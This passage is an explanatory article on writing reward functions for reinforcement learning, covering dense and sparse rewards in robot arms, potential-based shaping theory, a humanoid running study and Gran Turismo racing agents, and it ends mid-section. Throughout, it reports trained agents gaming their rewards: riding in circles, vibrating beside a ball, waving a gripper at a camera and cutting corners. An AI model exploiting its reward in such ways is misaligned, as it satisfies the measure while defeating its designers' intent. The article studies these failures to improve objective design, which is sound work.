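# What hand-written rewards in robotics teach about specifying objectives for AI

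## What a reward function is and why engineers add intermediate rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. After each action, a rule chosen by the designers, called the reward function, gives the program a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total. Engineers have used this method to train walking robots, robot hands and programs that drive racing cars. They usually write the reward function by hand as a sum of many small terms, watch what the robot learns, and change the terms when it learns something they did not intend.

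Developers of large language models now use reinforcement learning too. The rewards often come from a second neural network trained to predict human judgements, or from a program that checks answers. Robotics has a longer record of what happens when people write a goal as a numerical reward. It is still unclear which findings about hand-written rewards also hold when the reward is learned and the agent works in language.

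### The learning loop

One task in robosuite, a toolkit for simulating robot arms, is to lift a cube off a table. At each step, the simulator supplies the *state*: the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper's fingers, and the position of the cube. The *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the state into an *action*, which here is a command to the motors. The simulator computes the next twentieth of a second, the reward function returns a number, and the loop starts again from the new state. In robosuite's examples, the loop runs 200 times, so one attempt, or *episode*, lasts ten seconds. Then the simulator puts the cube somewhere else and the arm tries again.

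The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at step 130 adds about 0.27 to the return.

The learning algorithm runs thousands of episodes and shifts the network's weights so that actions followed by better-than-expected returns become more likely. The rewards are its only information about the engineer's goal, which is for the arm to lift cubes.

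### Why a reward for success alone is hard to learn from

The obvious reward for this task is 1 when the cube is in the air and 0 otherwise. This is called a *sparse* reward. *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* (Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues, 2020) points out that sparse rewards are often easy to define and, because they concern only success, do little to bias how the robot solves the task.

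An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so it earns a reward only if it happens to bring the gripper to the cube, close the fingers around it and raise the arm without letting go. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it touches the cube in one of every 20 episodes, grips it in one of every 50 of those, and lifts it in one of every 100 of those. The first reward would then arrive after about 100,000 episodes, or eleven and a half days of continuous motion on a real arm. Until then every episode has a return of zero, which gives the algorithm no basis for ranking one action above another.

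Experiments support this. At DeepMind, Hertweck and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated arm a reward of 1 only when its touch sensor fired with the gripper at least 15 centimetres above the basket that held the block. With that reward alone, the arm never learned to lift. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, Singh, Abbeel and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot hands with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm in robotics. PPO failed with a sparse task reward and succeeded with an existing hand-engineered one. Even the sparse reward included some credit for progress towards the target, but only once the object was off the table. When an expert policy did the lifting, the first reward still came only around step 130.

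Success-only rewards fail when combined with blind exploration, but both groups got good results from them by adding other guidance. Singh and colleagues added a reward for following the predicted motion of a human hand. Hertweck and colleagues trained separate policies on simple side tasks, such as shifting the patch of coloured pixels in the camera image, and let the lifting policy learn from the data those policies gathered. With this method, a real arm learned to lift a block in about 9,000 episodes, or six days.

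### Writing a dense reward

The usual remedy is to reward the steps on the way. A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at most steps, and for the cube it might look like this:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{reach}} + w_2 r_{\text{grasp}} + w_3 r_{\text{lift}} + w_4 r_{\text{hold}}$$

Each $r$ on the right is a *reward term* and each $w$ is the weight the engineer gives it. One reasonable set of definitions is:

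- $r_{\text{reach}} = 1 - \tanh(10d)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from gripper to cube. The term is close to 0 at 30 centimetres, about 0.24 at 10 and about 0.80 at 2.
- $r_{\text{grasp}} = 1$ while the fingers grip the cube, and 0 otherwise.
- $r_{\text{lift}}$ rises from 0 to 1 as the cube goes from the table to the target height, and then stops rising.
- $r_{\text{hold}} = 1$ while the cube stays at the target height, and 0 otherwise.

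Now a random twitch towards the cube earns slightly more reward than a twitch away from it, so the algorithm has a signal to learn from starting in the first episode. In Hertweck and colleagues' comparison, an arm with a reward for reaching and grasping learned faster than one guided by the side tasks. They also note that this reward takes considerable effort to specify and requires knowing where the object is, which on a real robot means calibrating cameras and estimating the object's position.

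Small details in published reward functions are often there to close a loophole. *GOTT* (2026), which trains robot hands to manipulate objects, rewards height only while the hand is grasping, and caps the lift reward so that throwing the object upward earns nothing extra. Hertweck and colleagues rewarded a change in the camera image in one direction without penalising the change back, and the arm learned to wave its gripper in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block and collecting reward each time. They fixed this by subtracting reward for the backward change. The fix is closely related to potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward is the discounted change in a score assigned to states.

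### One number, two jobs

A dense reward specifies what the designer wants by giving some behaviour a higher return than other behaviour. It also guides learning by rewarding a policy that cannot yet do the task. The learning algorithm receives only the sum of the reward terms, so it treats those that define the goal and those added as guidance in the same way. The reward for gripping the cube was meant as a hint, but it adds to the return even if the robot never completes the task.

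The reward values in robosuite's lifting task show how this can go wrong. At each step, the arm earns up to 1 for reaching the cube, 0.25 for gripping it and 1 for lifting it. Holding the cube in the air therefore earns 2.25 per step, while gripping it on the table earns 1.25. Over a full episode, lifting earns much more than gripping, so the reward looks like a sound statement of what the designer wants.

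But intermediate rewards can also discourage an arm from lifting the cube. Halfway through training, an arm might still drop the cube out of reach in half of its attempts to lift. If it is gripping the cube with 100 steps left, trying to lift earns 112.5 on average (half of 225, ignoring discounting), while keeping still earns 125 from the intermediate rewards that guided it to the cube. Training will therefore push the arm towards keeping still, which gives it no practice at lifting. Under the success-only reward, trying to lift earns 112.5 on average and keeping still earns 0, so the arm keeps trying.

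*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a training log for a robot arm learning to lift a cube. A language model wrote the reward code, but it used the same form engineers use: a penalty for distance, a penalty for large movements, half a point per step for gripping the cube, and one point per step once the cube reached the target height. At 192,000 training steps, the arm was earning about 77 points an episode for gripping the cube, so it held the cube for roughly 155 of 200 steps. It earned nothing for lifting, and its success rate was zero.

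The next version of the reward quadrupled the penalty for distance and made the lifting reward proportional to height, which made things worse in a different way. Under this version, an episode in which the arm lifted the cube had a return of about −170, and one in which it failed had about −33. The penalties had piled up before the lift, and the lifting reward came too late and was too small to offset them. The revised reward therefore also failed at its first job, because it ranked a failure above a success. The version after that raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10 and halved both penalties.

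No setting of the weights removes the tension in general. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward writing, describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly matched to the designer's intent and rewards that match it but are hard to learn from. Engineers mostly choose a balance by trial and error. Lee (2026), in the university lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, suggests starting with strong guidance and gradually reducing it as the policy improves, but warns that abrupt changes can create new loopholes.

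### The reward and the task metric

Sun and colleagues could see something was wrong because they measured success separately from reward. The *task metric* is the measure of success the designer cares about. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a cube task to distinguish the objective, the reward and the metric. The objective is to pick up the cube and hold it at the target height for two seconds. The reward is a sum of terms for reaching, lifting and holding. The metric is the share of test episodes with a successful two-second hold, so eight successes in ten give 0.8.

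Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto drew this distinction in 2009, and it leads to a compact statement of what a reward designer is trying to do:

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A_M(R))\big]$$

$A_M(R)$ is the policy that a learning procedure produces by training on reward $R$ in environment $M$, and $F$ is the metric used to score that policy. The best reward is the one whose trained policy scores highest on $F$, and it need not resemble $F$. A reward that works for one algorithm or a short training run may be a poor choice for a different algorithm or a longer run.

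Besides the return, Lee recommends tracking success, broken constraints and each reward term separately, since a wrong sign or a badly scaled term can produce a high return without success. The success metric also has gaps, because an arm that jerks repeatedly while holding the cube for two seconds still counts as a success.

### How developers reward language models

The learning loop fits language models fairly well. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole answer. A language agent works over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, so its actions also include commands, whose results become part of the state. The algorithm can be the same too. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers the full training loop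 for language models with PPO.

Measuring is harder. Nobody can write down the distance between a draft and a helpful answer as they can the distance between a gripper and a cube. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a neural network to predict the choice. This network is a *learned reward model*. AI systems sometimes make the comparisons in place of people. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, after two statisticians who published on paired comparisons in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

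$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or a 73% chance that the person picks A. If A scores 3 instead, the chance rises to 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score of 2 from the network therefore means only that people are predicted to prefer that answer to one that scores 1, not that the answer is good.

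The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable far outside it, so they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made an answer 100 times as probable, the answer loses about 0.46 points. The formula is again a weighted sum, and people still choose the weight $\beta$.

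Some tasks need no reward model. A program can run a test suite on the code a model wrote, or compare the last line of a calculation with the known answer, and return 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. This is called a *verifiable reward*. Like the success check for the cube, it measures only what the program checks.

A checker or a reward model may score only the finished work, and that score is called an *outcome reward*. A *process reward* scores the intermediate steps. If a ten-line solution goes wrong at line four, an outcome reward gives it zero, while a process reward can credit the first three lines. Process rewards serve the same purpose as the rewards for reaching and grasping in the cube task. However, engineers can measure the gripper's distance from the cube with a tape measure, while another model usually has to judge whether a line of reasoning is good.

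A language model has also learned from a vast amount of text before this training starts, so unlike the untrained arm, it solves some training problems on its first tries. A success-only reward can reinforce those successful attempts. On problems it never solves, every attempt scores zero, just as for the arm.

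## Theory: when extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure of a dense reward. The agent's task was to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. An untrained agent never gets that far, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. On each lap it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

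A soccer-playing robot failed in much the same way. David Andre and Astro Teller wanted it to keep possession, so they rewarded it for touching the ball, but it learned to vibrate beside the ball to touch it as often as possible. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such "bugs" to the form of the extra reward and worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best.

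Both teams had added a *shaping reward*, a reward that guides learning but is not part of the goal. A shaping reward has *policy invariance* if adding it does not change which policies are best.

### A bonus for getting closer

A simple corridor example reproduces the bicycle's fault with exact numbers. An agent stands three steps from a goal worth 10, and reaching the goal ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99, and there are no other rewards. Walking straight to the goal has a return of 10 × 0.99² ≈ 9.8, while pacing back and forth forever has a return of 0.

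Now the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step closer. Walking to the goal collects three bonuses on the way, which brings its return to about 12.8. An agent that steps forward, steps back and repeats collects a bonus on every second step:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2} \approx 50.3$$

Pacing now earns about four times as much reward as reaching the goal. The best policy walks to the last square before the goal and paces there, for a return of 50.7.

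In this corridor, walking to the goal remains the best policy as long as the bonus is below about 0.2 per step. If the goal were worth 1 instead of 10, that limit would fall to about 0.02. The safe size depends on the goal's reward, the discount factor and the layout, and in a real robot task the engineer rarely knows enough to calculate it.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and to pay the agent for the discounted change in that score. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ the shaping reward is

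$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the learner uses. The agent trains on the original reward plus $F$. The theorem is that, for any choice of $\Phi$, the best policies for the combined reward are exactly the best policies for the original one.

The proof takes a few lines. Add up the discounted shaping rewards along any path $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

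$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)+\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)+\dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy, and their order stays the same.

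The result also holds for policies that are not optimal. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. If a policy's return is 0.5 below the best before shaping, it is still 0.5 below the best afterwards.

In the corridor, the natural potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. A step forward from the start earns 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02, and the step back earns −0.97. The table gives the returns under this potential and some others.

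| Extra reward | Walk to the goal | Pace to and fro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 1 for each step closer | 12.8 | 50.3 | −37.5 |
| Φ = −distance | 12.8 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Φ = −100 × distance | 309.8 | 300.0 | 9.8 |
| Φ = +distance | 6.8 | −3.0 | 9.8 |

Pacing still earns some shaping reward under the potential. A round trip earns about 0.06, and an endless series of them adds up to 3.0. Walking to the goal also earns 3.0 in shaping rewards, plus the prize. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that single steps of a loop can earn a lot, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward above that of the others by looping. This corrects a description of the theorem that people sometimes give, that loops earn no shaping reward.

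Hertweck and colleagues penalised retreat to stop their arm from waving its gripper in front of the camera, and the passing bonus for a racing agent in the game Gran Turismo uses the same principle. This principle would also help the arm in the cube example, which did better by keeping its grip than by risking a lift. Suppose the engineer turns the rewards for reaching and gripping into potentials and leaves the lifting reward unchanged. Ignoring discounting as before, the arm no longer earns 125 points for keeping still. An attempt to lift that works half the time is then worth 50 points more than keeping still, however large the gripping term is.

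### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying the original reward by a positive constant may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the task. In the corridor, a flat bonus of 0.1 per step closer is not the difference of any potential, but it is harmless when the goal is worth 10. If the goal is worth only 1, the same bonus makes the agent pace. Only the potential-based form is safe in every task, so it is the one to use when the designer cannot check whether another bonus is harmless.

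Later work identifies which reward changes become safe when more is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Bahrpeyma reviews several more general constructions by Forbes and colleagues, who focused mostly on curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. One construction allows any bonus that depends on the past, provided that later deductions cancel it in full by the end of the episode. Another corrects the bonus at each step using the learner's estimates of future reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are far apart, that version kept the benefit of curiosity, while earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. Its guarantee assumes that the learning algorithm settles on a stable policy, which is hard to verify in advance.

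### Where the episode ends

The proof above eliminated the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, by letting the path run forever. In robot training, episodes end when the robot succeeds, falls over or runs out of time, so the term remains and depends on where the agent finished. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example in which this term changes the best action. From the starting state, one action leads to an ending with a reward of 0 and the other to an ending with a reward of 100. The designer has given the first ending a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the starting state a potential of 0. With shaping, the first ending gives a return of 1000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ. At γ = 0.99, these are 990 and about 110. The agent picks the wrong ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

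The fix is to set the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in. The two endings then give rewards of 0 and 100, as they should. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but he shows in the 2017 paper that this only moves the problem one step back, to the states just before the end. If a time limit ends an episode in the middle of the corridor, the potential of that square also counts as zero for that episode, but the square keeps its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

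Even adding a constant to every reward can cause the same problem. Adding 1 per step in the corridor makes walking to the goal worth 12.8 and staying out of it forever worth 100. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a constant reward is equivalent to a constant potential, here −100 everywhere. It changes the best policy because the goal also has a potential of −100. If the goal's potential is set to zero, the last step adds 100 instead of 1, so walking there is worth 109.8, which is again 9.8 more than staying out.

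The rule can mislead a robot early in training. If a walking robot's potential is minus its distance to the target, and it falls 50 metres away and ends the episode, the potential jumps from −50 to 0 and the robot receives 50 points at once. A robot that walks to the target collects the same total in small amounts, so the rewards balance out over whole episodes, but a robot that cannot yet walk will mostly see the large reward for falling. Müller and Kudenko describe in general terms how, depending on the numbers, the shaping can draw early exploration towards any ending, or away from every ending including the goal.

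### What the theorem leaves open

Invariance applies to the best policy, the one training would reach with unlimited time and a perfect learning algorithm. It holds for bad potentials as well as good ones. The last row of the corridor table uses a potential that rises with distance from the goal. The agent loses about 1 point with each step forward, so all its early experience pushes it away from the goal, but arriving still earns 9.8 points more than pacing.

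Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state, and correct an entry every time the agent tries that action in that state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a learner that gets potential-based shaping rewards with one that gets none but whose estimates each start out higher by $\Phi(s)$. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections at every step. Their estimates for a state therefore always differ by the same amount for every action, so any rule that chooses by comparing the estimates for different actions behaves the same way in both. That covers nearly all the rules in common use, including taking the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random actions.

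In this setting, a potential amounts to an initial guess about how good each state is. Experience gradually overwrites the guess, so it can't alter the final answer. A good guess saves time, and the ideal one is the true best return from each state, because then, as Müller and Kudenko explain, every right move has a shaped reward of exactly zero and every wrong move has a negative one. A bad guess can slow learning greatly. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent looking for a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions if its estimates start too low, but only polynomial time if they start too high and its actions have predictable effects.

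Even the ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko gave it to an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the initial value shared by all its Q-values, which doesn't affect which policy is best. When the Q-values started at 1 or −1, the agent had still not converged after 100,000 steps. At 1, the value of each action it tried fell below those of the untried actions, so it had to try them all. At −1, the value of a wrong action tried early could rise above the rest, and the agent kept repeating it. At 0, the agent converged quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and moving the initial value 0.01 away from 0 fixed that.

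Discounting can also make the shaping reward penalise progress. Suppose a state has a potential of 100 and the next one has 100.5. The agent has made progress, but with γ = 0.99 its shaping reward is 0.99 × 100.5 − 100, or about −0.5. In general, an improvement smaller than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$ is penalised. With negative potentials, a small retreat can be rewarded. This matters for robots because a controller that acts a hundred times a second makes very little progress per action. To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential everywhere except at the end states, which in theory should make no difference. In their tests it sped up learning, including with neural networks, but it can make the shaping rewards at the end of an episode more misleading.

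Wiewiora's equivalence also covers only a certain family of algorithms, and only when they keep a separate table entry for each state. Bahrpeyma warns against extending it to neural networks, where correcting one estimate changes others. With PPO, the theorem about the best policy still applies, but there is little theory about the policy that a finite training run will produce.

And the theorem takes the original reward as given. If that reward is wrong, potential-based shaping faithfully preserves the error.

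### Potentials that change, and advice in any form

Writing down a good potential requires knowing roughly how valuable each state is, which is much of what the learner is there to find out. An attractive alternative is to let the potential improve during training. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that this is allowed. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential in force at step $t$, the shaping reward becomes

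$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

Each state gets the potential in force when the agent was there. The middle terms still cancel, and the extra rewards add up to minus the starting state's initial potential. The proof doesn't depend on where the updates come from, so they could come from human feedback or a neural network. Some recent models that estimate a robot's progress from video supply potentials of this kind.

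The timing is easy to get wrong in practice. Many algorithms store past moves and learn from them again later. Suppose a robot moved between two states when both had a potential of 2, and the updated network now gives both a potential of 5. If the software refreshes the second state's potential but keeps the stored value for the first, the robot receives 0.99 × 5 − 2 = 2.95 for a move that achieved nothing. Bahrpeyma notes that this mismatch breaks the guarantee. Refreshing both potentials restores the correct form for that moment, but the reward then keeps changing during learning, and the theorem doesn't cover whether learning still converges.

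Expert knowledge is often about actions rather than states. "Push the cart towards the side the pole is leaning", for example, is awkward to express as a score for states. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) tried to convert such advice automatically. Their method takes any reward function an expert writes, flips its sign, and trains a second set of value estimates on it while the agent learns the main task. These estimates serve as a changing potential. The paper showed that once the estimates have settled, the resulting shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average.

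They tested it on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the far corner, designed as a miniature of the bicycle problem. The expert's reward was 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received this reward directly got worse as training went on, because they learned to move back and collect it again. Agents with the converted version learned faster than agents with no advice. The direct reward did less damage on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the aim is to keep going for as long as possible and looping doesn't conflict with it.

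Five years later, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found a mistake in the proof, which they described in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. A potential that scores actions as well as states shifts the estimates of different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to correct for the shift when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues used the potential's initial value for the correction and, because they had set it to zero, concluded that no correction was needed. This holds only at the first step. At every later step $t$, the shift is the current $\Phi_t$, which is no longer zero.

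The error had gone unnoticed because the original experiments used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice on a grid of four squares, with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent with converted advice never settled on the shortest route, and making it explore more didn't help. With the right correction it found the shortest route, but good advice now made it learn more slowly than an agent with no advice. The stored potential kept growing more negative for the recommended actions, so the correction subtracted more than the shaping had added.

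The two aims conflict because a converted reward that matches the advice for every action also rewards loops whenever the advice does. Behboudian and colleagues' alternative leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately and uses it to bias its choice of actions, reducing the bias to zero over a set number of episodes. This passed their tests with both good and bad advice, but they chose the number of episodes according to the quality of the advice (on the small grid, 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one). A designer who already knew how good the advice was would not have needed the protection.

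### A test on a running humanoid

Most of the evidence for potential-based shaping comes from grid worlds and pole-balancing tasks. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested it on a task closer to engineering practice, teaching a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run. They locked the arms, which left ten leg joints to control. The robot had to follow speed and turning commands, at up to about 3.5 metres per second, while the simulator pushed it and varied the friction of the ground. They trained it with PPO on 4,096 simulated copies at once, and each training run took about half an hour on one desktop computer.

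They first tuned a baseline reward with eight terms. Two rewarded matching the commanded speed and turn, and the rest penalised jerky commands, high torques, joints near their limits, and falls or other failures that ended the episode. Then they added three terms that are common in work on humanoids, for keeping the body upright, keeping it at a height of 0.6 metres, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical. One version applied these terms in the ordinary way, based on the robot's posture and height at each moment. The other used the same formulas as potentials and rewarded changes in their values. They trained each version, and the baseline alone, ten times and compared the results on the baseline reward only.

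All three ended up with similar scores. The potential-based version scored slightly higher and reached its final score slightly sooner, an advantage Jeon and colleagues call marginal. Its scores also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 for the baseline.

The clearest difference appeared when they trained with different weights, varying one shaping term at a time from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based terms gave much the same result across this range. With ordinary shaping, a large weight made the robot neglect running in favour of the shaping term. The term for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body naturally sways and leans into turns.

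The corridor arithmetic explains much of this. The upright term is at most 1 at any moment. Added as an ordinary reward with its tuned weight of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, it can contribute up to 500 to a return, while matching the commanded speed can contribute 1,000. As a potential with its tuned weight of 1, it can contribute no more than about 1 in total, so it stays small even when multiplied by ten.

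The researchers did not use the theorem's exact formula. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, for the reason Müller and Kudenko analyse, so they replaced the factor with 1 in that term only. They acknowledge that this technically gives up invariance. Apart from a constant, the departure amounts to ordinary shaping at $1-\gamma$ times the weight, or one hundredth of it here. That is small enough to be harmless in most cases, but a designer who raised the weight a thousandfold would notice the effect.

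The baseline reward is also an imperfect measure for comparing the methods, because the researchers found that it didn't capture everything they wanted. Robots trained on it alone ran with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. Ordinary shaping tracked the commanded speed most closely of the three methods, although it earned slightly less total baseline reward than training on the baseline alone. The study also covers only one simulated robot and one task, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for both kinds of shaping.

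### Why ordinary shaping persists

Jeon and colleagues recommend the potential-based form whenever possible, and converting an existing term takes one line of code. They also report that most successful work in robotics uses ordinary shaping. Some of the reasons are practical. An ordinary term depends only on the present state or action, so an engineer can read its value off a plot and see what it means. With a potential, the engineer must also account for the discount factor, episode endings and the length of a time step, and a mistake in any of them is hard to spot. The promised gain in training speed was marginal on the humanoid. When a training run takes half an hour, an engineer can quickly try another set of weights instead.

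A better reason is that many terms in a robot's reward describe what the engineer wants, rather than hint at how to achieve it. Engineers penalise torque and jerky motion because they want a machine that doesn't overheat or shake itself apart. These penalties depend on the action as well as the state, so the 1999 form doesn't fit them. An engineer wouldn't want it to, because a reward that cannot change the best policy cannot make that policy gentler. Other terms are partly guidance and partly specification. With ordinary shaping, the humanoid ran with its body at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the reward's target of 0.6. With the same term as a potential, it ran at 0.639 metres. The second result is better if the target was only meant to help the robot stay on its feet while it learned, but it is a failure if the engineer needed the robot to fit under something.

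## Case reports from autonomous racing

The humanoid experiment compared two ways of using terms its designers had already chosen. Papers usually print only the final reward, so they rarely describe how a team arrived at its terms. Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is better documented. Sony AI trained it to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation driving simulator made by Polyphony Digital, and in October 2021 four copies of it beat a team of four of the world's best players. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) explains the purpose of each term in the agent's reward. The team's blog posts and the journal's published review file describe several of the failures during development.

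GT Sophy chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake ten times a second. Its discount factor is 0.9896, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts about 0.2% as much. The team did not include a reward for winning, which would have had almost no effect until the last few corners. All eight kinds of term in the reward concern what happened since the previous decision.

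### Driving fast alone

The obvious way to reward a fast lap is to give the car a fixed penalty for every moment until it finishes. According to a draft quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File*, the team tried this and the agent did not learn to complete the track. Until a car finishes its first lap, every way of driving gets the same penalty, so the agent can't tell which is better, as with the arm that had never lifted a cube.

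The team rewarded progress instead, following earlier research by Sony and the University of Zurich:

$$R_{\text{progress}} = \ell(s') - \ell(s)$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance in metres from the start of the track to the point on the centre line nearest the car. Each lap adds the same total, so a car that makes more progress in a given time is lapping faster. *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the solo reward of that period as progress minus a penalty for hitting walls.

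Progress alone also rewards some bad driving. A car can use a wall to change direction quickly, which is the reason *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) gives for its own wall penalty. A car can also take a shortcut across the inside of a corner. GT Sophy therefore earns no progress while it is off the course, and it pays a penalty:

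$$R_{\text{off}} = -(t'_{\text{off}} - t_{\text{off}})\,v^2$$

Here $t_{\text{off}}$ is the total time the car has spent off the course and $v$ is its speed in kilometres per hour. The team squared the speed because cutting a corner can gain a lot of ground. The wall penalty has the same form, with time against a wall in place of time off the course.

The squared penalties could become so large that they made training unstable, so the team had to limit the size of the updates to the network that estimates future reward. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where the car can exceed 300 km/h, the team made the off-course penalty proportional to speed instead of its square. They also doubled it in the difficult first and last chicanes, which are tight sequences of bends.

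A fourth term penalises the agent when its tyres slip in a different direction from the one they point in. Sony AI's *Training the World’s Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* (2022) explains that the other three terms should be enough to learn from, and that this one speeds up learning. It is an ordinary shaping reward, so it could also change which policy is best. Sony AI left it out at Sarthe.

Wurman and colleagues tested the off-course penalty by removing it on a second track, Lago Maggiore. With the penalty, the agent averaged 114.47 seconds a lap over five training runs and stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps. Without it, the average lap took 115.07 seconds and 90% of laps were clean. The penalty therefore made the agent 0.6 seconds a lap faster, nearly three times the margin between GT Sophy and the human champion in a time trial there. At Sarthe, however, an agent without the penalty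 lapped faster by cutting corners, though the game would have given it 28 seconds in penalties.

The solo reward also worked beyond the tracks where the team developed it. They used the same approach with a different car on the Nürburgring Nordschleife, a 20.8-kilometre track with more than 150 corners. The agent lapped it in 5 minutes 22.975 seconds, nearly four seconds faster than the best human time.

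Even a well-chosen penalty can stop working during training. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) describes agents trained with GT Sophy's reward to drive alone at Maggiore. As they improved, they left the course so rarely that examples of the penalty became scarce in the stored experience they learned from. The agents would stay on the track for several rounds of training, start cutting corners again, be penalized, and return to the track. Late in training, 25% of the saved policies left the course during a three-lap test. Without changing the reward, the researchers set aside 1% of each training batch for examples of cars leaving and rejoining the track. The figure fell to 11%, with nearly the same lap times.

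### Learning to overtake

Wurman and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for progress learned to settle in behind an opponent that was fast enough, where it collected large rewards without risking a crash.

An example with invented speeds shows how little the agent gave up by following the car ahead. Suppose the agent could cover 8 metres per decision, about 290 km/h, and the car ahead is 1% slower. Following lowers the agent's return by about 8 points out of 770. A failed pass that leaves it stationary for five seconds lowers the return by about 310. Overtaking is therefore worth trying only if the chance of such an accident is below about 2.5%.

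The team added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars:

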